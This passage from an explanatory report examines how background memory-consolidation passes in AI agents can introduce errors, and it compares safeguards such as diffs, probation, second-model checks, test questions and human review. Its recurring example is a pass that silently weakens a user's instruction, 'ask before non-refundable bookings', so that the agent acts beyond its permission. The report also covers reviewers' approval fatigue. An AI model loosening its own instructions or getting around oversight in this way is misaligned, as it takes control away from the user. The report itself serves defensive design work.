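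Neither Louck's system nor Xu and colleagues' prevents a laundered claim from appearing in an answer. If Marta asks for Telha's account number and makes the transfer in her own banking app, the assistant never attempts a payment that the software could block. The assistant would have to tell her that the number came from a web page, which it can do only if the consolidation pass kept a record of the source.

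## Checking background changes before an agent acts on them

If a consolidation pass drops Marta's seafood allergy from memory, her assistant may recommend a seafood restaurant. Software that blocks a payment until she confirms the account number can't prevent this, so a person or a program has to check the change to memory itself.

### The objection and its replies

The case against letting a pass rewrite memory unsupervised has four premises:

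1. An agent acts on its memory as if it were true.
2. A consolidation pass changes that memory while nobody is watching.
3. Passes sometimes make mistakes.
4. The changes carry over into later sessions.

Together they imply that an agent will eventually act on a mistake nobody has seen, possibly many times. Du adds that some mistakes prevent their own correction. An agent that wrongly concludes that a service always fails will stop using it and so never learn that it works.

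An agent can check a memory entry against its source before acting on it. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a coding assistant whose memory entries each cite the lines of code that support them. Before using an entry, the agent reads those lines. If they contradict the entry or no longer exist, its instructions encourage it to save a corrected version. GitHub considered an offline clean-up service but decided against starting with one, because it would have been complex and expensive, and agents would still have had to reconcile entries with the current code.

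GitHub tested this by planting false entries, and reports that agents found the contradictions in every case. It doesn't give the number of cases, and the planted entries cited irrelevant or nonexistent code, which is easier to catch than an entry that misreads the right lines. Entries also expire after 28 days as a further protection, according to *Agentic memory for GitHub Copilot is in public preview* (GitHub, 2026). Checking entries this way suits code because the agent can read the code itself. Marta's assistant can similarly check her hotel against a booking email, but it has no file that can confirm her preference for trains.

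A pass that runs at night can also leave a record for people to review. OpenClaw writes a short summary of each rewrite to a diary file, and Anthropic's Dreams keeps a log of the run. These records help only if someone reads them, and some OpenClaw users may not know they exist because dreaming now runs by default at 3 a.m. According to an earlier version of its documentation, dreaming was off until the user enabled it.

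Background passes make mistakes, but agents also make mistakes when they save notes during a session, and without a pass those can stay in the store indefinitely. Whether a pass helps depends on how many entries are already wrong. At the rates used earlier, where a pass corrupts 2% of correct entries and repairs 20% of wrong ones, it reduces the number of errors only if more than about 9% of entries are wrong. In a store with 3% wrong entries, a pass would raise that share to 4.3%. Agents' mistakes are therefore a reason to run a pass on a store with many errors, but not on one with few, unless the pass rarely corrupts correct entries.

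Finally, an operator can restore an earlier version of the memory. This removes a mistake, but only after someone has noticed it, and it doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime.

Online writes contain errors whether or not anyone takes precautions. The other replies work only if the agent checks its sources, someone reads the record, or an operator spots the problem while the old version still exists.

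### One night's changes to Marta's notes

Suppose that a pass over Marta's notes proposes four changes:

| Current memory | Proposed memory | What the session logs contain |
|---|---|---|
| Two notes about a rail site and her passport number | Enter the passport number without spaces on the rail site. | The site rejected the number with spaces and accepted it without them. |
| Marta might move to Porto if her company approves a transfer. | Marta is moving to Porto. | She said "might" and hasn't mentioned a decision. |
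| Marta is allergic to shellfish. | No entry | She mentioned the allergy once, eight months ago. |
| Ask Marta before making a non-refundable booking. | Marta accepts non-refundable bookings. | The assistant asked about three such train tickets, and she approved each one. |

Only the change about the rail site is right. The common safeguards differ in which of the three mistakes they would catch:

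| Safeguard | False claim about the move | Missing allergy | Weakened instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of differences | Shows it | Shows it if the list includes deletions | Shows it, but it looks like a harmless preference |
| Marta's approval | She knows it is false | She may overlook it | She may not realize what it permits |
| Saved versions | Allow a correction once someone notices | Allow a correction once someone notices | Restore the instruction but don't refund a booking |
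| Probation | Catches it if she says the transfer fell through | Misses it if only new entries have to wait | Probably misses it, since each approval seems to confirm it |
| Second model with the logs | Catches it from the word "might" | Catches it only if the model also checks deletions | Catches it if the model can tell approving a ticket from changing a rule |
| Test questions | Catch it if a question covers the move | Catch it if a question covers allergies | Catch it if a question covers such bookings |

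### Lists of differences and saved versions

Du reports that some teams found a simple "memory diff" more useful for diagnosing faults than ordinary logs. The diff lists what changed between two turns of a conversation, and it is easiest to read when a background pass changes entries one at a time. If a model rewrites a whole page, nearly every line differs, and the reader has to compare two full versions.

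OpenClaw reduces this problem by limiting what the model writes. The model decides which entries to add, merge or replace, and ordinary code then builds the file from source snippets and leaves unrelated entries alone. This makes a change from "might" to "is" less likely. But the summary for users contains only counts and short highlights, so it may not mention every lost entry. By default, the software rejects a rewrite for losing entries only if more than a quarter disappear. A store of 40 entries could lose ten in one night, including the allergy, without exceeding that limit.

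OpenClaw saves the previous file before each rewrite. Anthropic's managed memory saves a version of an entry each time it changes and keeps those versions even after someone deletes the entry. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says these versions last 30 days, though the most recent ones stay longer. There is no restore command, so the developer has to find the old text and write it back. If the entry about Marta's allergy disappeared in March and she next ordered seafood in June, the old version might still be there, but someone would first have to know that the entry had existed.

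### Probation

Du proposes a system with two buffers. New memories go into a temporary buffer and move to long-term storage only after the system has verified them again, removed duplicates and scored their importance. Du doesn't specify how long memories should stay in the temporary buffer, what criteria they must meet to move to long-term storage, or what happens if the temporary buffer fills up before then.

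Waiting helps only if contrary evidence turns up. If each session has a 2% chance of revealing that an entry is false, the chance of finding out within 30 sessions is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

OpenClaw implements a version of probation. To pass, a candidate must reach a minimum score and have been retrieved by enough searches with enough different wordings. These thresholds remove many one-off details, but they measure how often a note comes up, not whether it is true. Marta talks about Porto a lot, so the false claim that she is moving there could easily pass, while her allergy, which she mentioned once, might not.

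Probation could protect the allergy entry if it also applied to deletions. The pass would mark the entry for removal but leave it in use for a month, so that a restaurant booking in that time could show it was still needed.

### Checks by a second model

A second model can compare each proposed entry with the session logs. It has to check whether the logs support each new claim and whether there was a good reason to remove each old one. Checking only new claims would miss the removal of the allergy. Like any comparison with the logs, this check can't find a mistake that is also in the logs.

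Some notes are easier to test by trying them out. Vali's *Active Dreaming Memory* describes an agent that groups similar failures and has a model write a rule to prevent them. The model then generates a new situation in which the rule should help, and the system tries the rule there. Only rules that succeed enter long-term memory.

Vali analyzed 100 consolidation events and reports that testing candidate rules in a simulated situation rejected 35% of them. The false-consolidation rate (false rules that passed the test) was 4.2%. When the model only reflected on the failures, without a simulated situation, it rejected 12% of candidate rules, and the false-consolidation rate was 18%. Removing the verification step from the full system lowered success from 85% to 65% on web-service tasks and from 78% to 45% on navigation tasks.

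The work is a single-author preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. All the tests used one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the main benchmark had 60 short tasks in areas such as database queries, programming and navigation. Vali doesn't explain how the analysis identified false rules. The 4.2% figure also can't be a whole number of rules out of 100, or out of the 65 that a 35% rejection rate would leave, though an event might involve more than one rule. The preprint reports average gains of 52 points over an agent without memory and 30 points over simple retrieval, but its results table shows 56 and 25.

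Even if the rate is accurate, about two rules in a store of 50 would be false. The number of faulty rules could be higher, because Vali lists rules that are too broad as a separate kind of failure, at 8%. The invented situations can also be wrong. In one case, the model invented a web service that confirmed its false assumption that all such services use the same login system. The method also works only for rules that a program can try out, so it can't check facts such as whether Marta is moving to Porto.

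### Test questions before and after a pass

A developer can write a fixed set of questions and have the agent answer them with the old memory and again with the new one. For Marta, these might include "Which foods should she avoid?" and "Can the assistant book a non-refundable hotel without asking?" If an answer changed, the agent would not use the new memory until someone had reviewed the change.

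A question can reveal a loss only if its answer depends on the missing entry. If a store has 100 entries, ten questions each depend on a different entry, and a pass loses three entries at random, the chance that at least one question reveals a loss is only about 27%. The questions should cover the entries whose loss would do the most harm. Someone also has to update the expected answers, since a test whose expected answer is still the hotel in Alfama would reject a correct change.

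The earlier OpenClaw documentation describes a related test called a shadow trial. The test compared an answer written without a proposed memory to one written with it, then recommended promoting, deferring or rejecting the memory. It only produced a report, and the software could still store a memory rated harmful.

### How well people review

Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, has an experimental feature called *Auto Memory* that uses a strict form of human approval and is off by default. A background agent reads past sessions and puts proposed edits in an inbox, and none takes effect until the user approves it. The agent proposes edits only when the evidence is strong, which keeps the inbox short.

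Reviewing 20 changes a night for one customer, at 15 seconds each, takes about 30 hours a year. A company can't realistically do this for thousands of customers. Its staff also wouldn't know whether Marta is moving, so she would have to review the changes herself.

The available measurements of reviewers' accuracy come from related tasks, and most are discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Hyrax, a software website, reports that human testers in Anthropic's study caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue. An automatic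 classifier caught 89% of the same commands, at a steady rate. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in the comparison.

People may read more carefully when there is less to approve. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before it starts work. Many of these rejections may be matters of taste, but users evidently don't approve plans automatically. A single list of memory changes each morning resembles a plan more than it resembles a stream of prompts, so reviewers might check it more carefully.

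*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A memory review could likewise show a change without its effect. The proposed memory "Marta accepts non-refundable bookings" looks harmless unless the screen also shows that the assistant will stop asking before it makes them.

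Omissions appear to be harder to catch than false claims. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's judgments of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the judgments. The experts caught 51% of false positives but only 40% of false negatives, and they objected to 10% of the correct judgments. If those rates carried over to a background pass that made 1,000 changes, 20 of them wrong, reviewers would catch about 9 of the 20 errors and object to 98 good changes.

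A clearer display may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate.

Showing reviewers the evidence may work better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that gave citations to people reviewing court cases. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they took 24% to 34% less time. A memory review could similarly show Marta's sentence containing "might" next to the claim that she is moving. It could also list deletions first and in full, so that reviewers can see what was omitted.

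### Matching the check to the content

Most tips about how to do a task don't need human approval. For example, if a tip says to enter a passport number without spaces on a rail site, the agent can try it and will lose only a minute if the tip is wrong. Saving earlier versions of the tips and running a few automatic tests is enough, unless a failed attempt would do damage, such as deleting a file.

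The agent should compare facts about a person with the logs, because it often can't test them by acting. Du recommends ranking what the user said above what the agent inferred, so a guess about Marta shouldn't replace her own words. The assistant can also postpone some checks until it has to act on the fact. It could keep "might move to Porto" indefinitely and ask her about it before helping her end a lease. Facts about health or safety need more protection, such as requiring her approval before a background pass deletes one.

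Sorting changes this way also makes human review more realistic. If two of the night's 20 changes concern health, money or permissions, Marta can read those two carefully and leave the rest to software.

### Whether a pass should change instructions

An instruction, unlike a fact, depends on someone's authority. If Marta moves to Porto, a note that she lives there is true no matter who writes it, but the assistant may make non-refundable bookings only if Marta permits it. Her approval of three train tickets doesn't grant that permission. It is just as consistent with her wanting to be asked every time, and she may have approved the tickets because the assistant asked.

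Letting a pass change instructions can still be useful, because instructions go out of date and contradict one another, and an agent may fail to save a new one. If Marta said "you don't need to ask me about train tickets anymore" and the assistant didn't record it, it will keep asking. She also gets used to approving without reading when many of the questions are unnecessary, so her approval is a weaker check on the actions that matter.

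A pass can solve most of these problems without the power to change anything. It can find the sentence in the log, show it to Marta and propose a new instruction. She answers one question and avoids many later ones. If an instruction has an end date, ordinary code can remove it on that day. Letting the pass apply its own conclusion would save her only that one question, and a mistake could cost her the price of a non-refundable hotel booking. Training a consolidator on task success could make such mistakes more likely, because an agent that doesn't stop to ask will often finish more tasks.

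An explicit restriction that the agent failed to save is a reasonable exception. If the log contains Marta's message "stop booking hotels without asking me," the pass could apply it at once and tell her in the next session. Applying a restriction by mistake usually just leads to an extra question, though it can do harm if the assistant has to act while she is unreachable. The pass should use her exact words and leave any broader interpretation to her.

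Existing products provide some of this separation. Gemini CLI's background agent can't directly edit settings, credentials or a project's instruction file. With Anthropic's stores, a developer could keep instructions in a read-only store and run consolidation passes on a separate store, though stores are writable by default.

Even when instructions are stored separately, the software still has to decide which notes are instructions. A background pass could put "Marta accepts non-refundable bookings" in the ordinary store because it is worded as a fact about her, and the assistant might then treat it as an exception to the rule. The software therefore has to classify each entry by what it would let the assistant do, however it is worded. Any entry that would let the assistant skip a question Marta told it to ask should go to her for approval.
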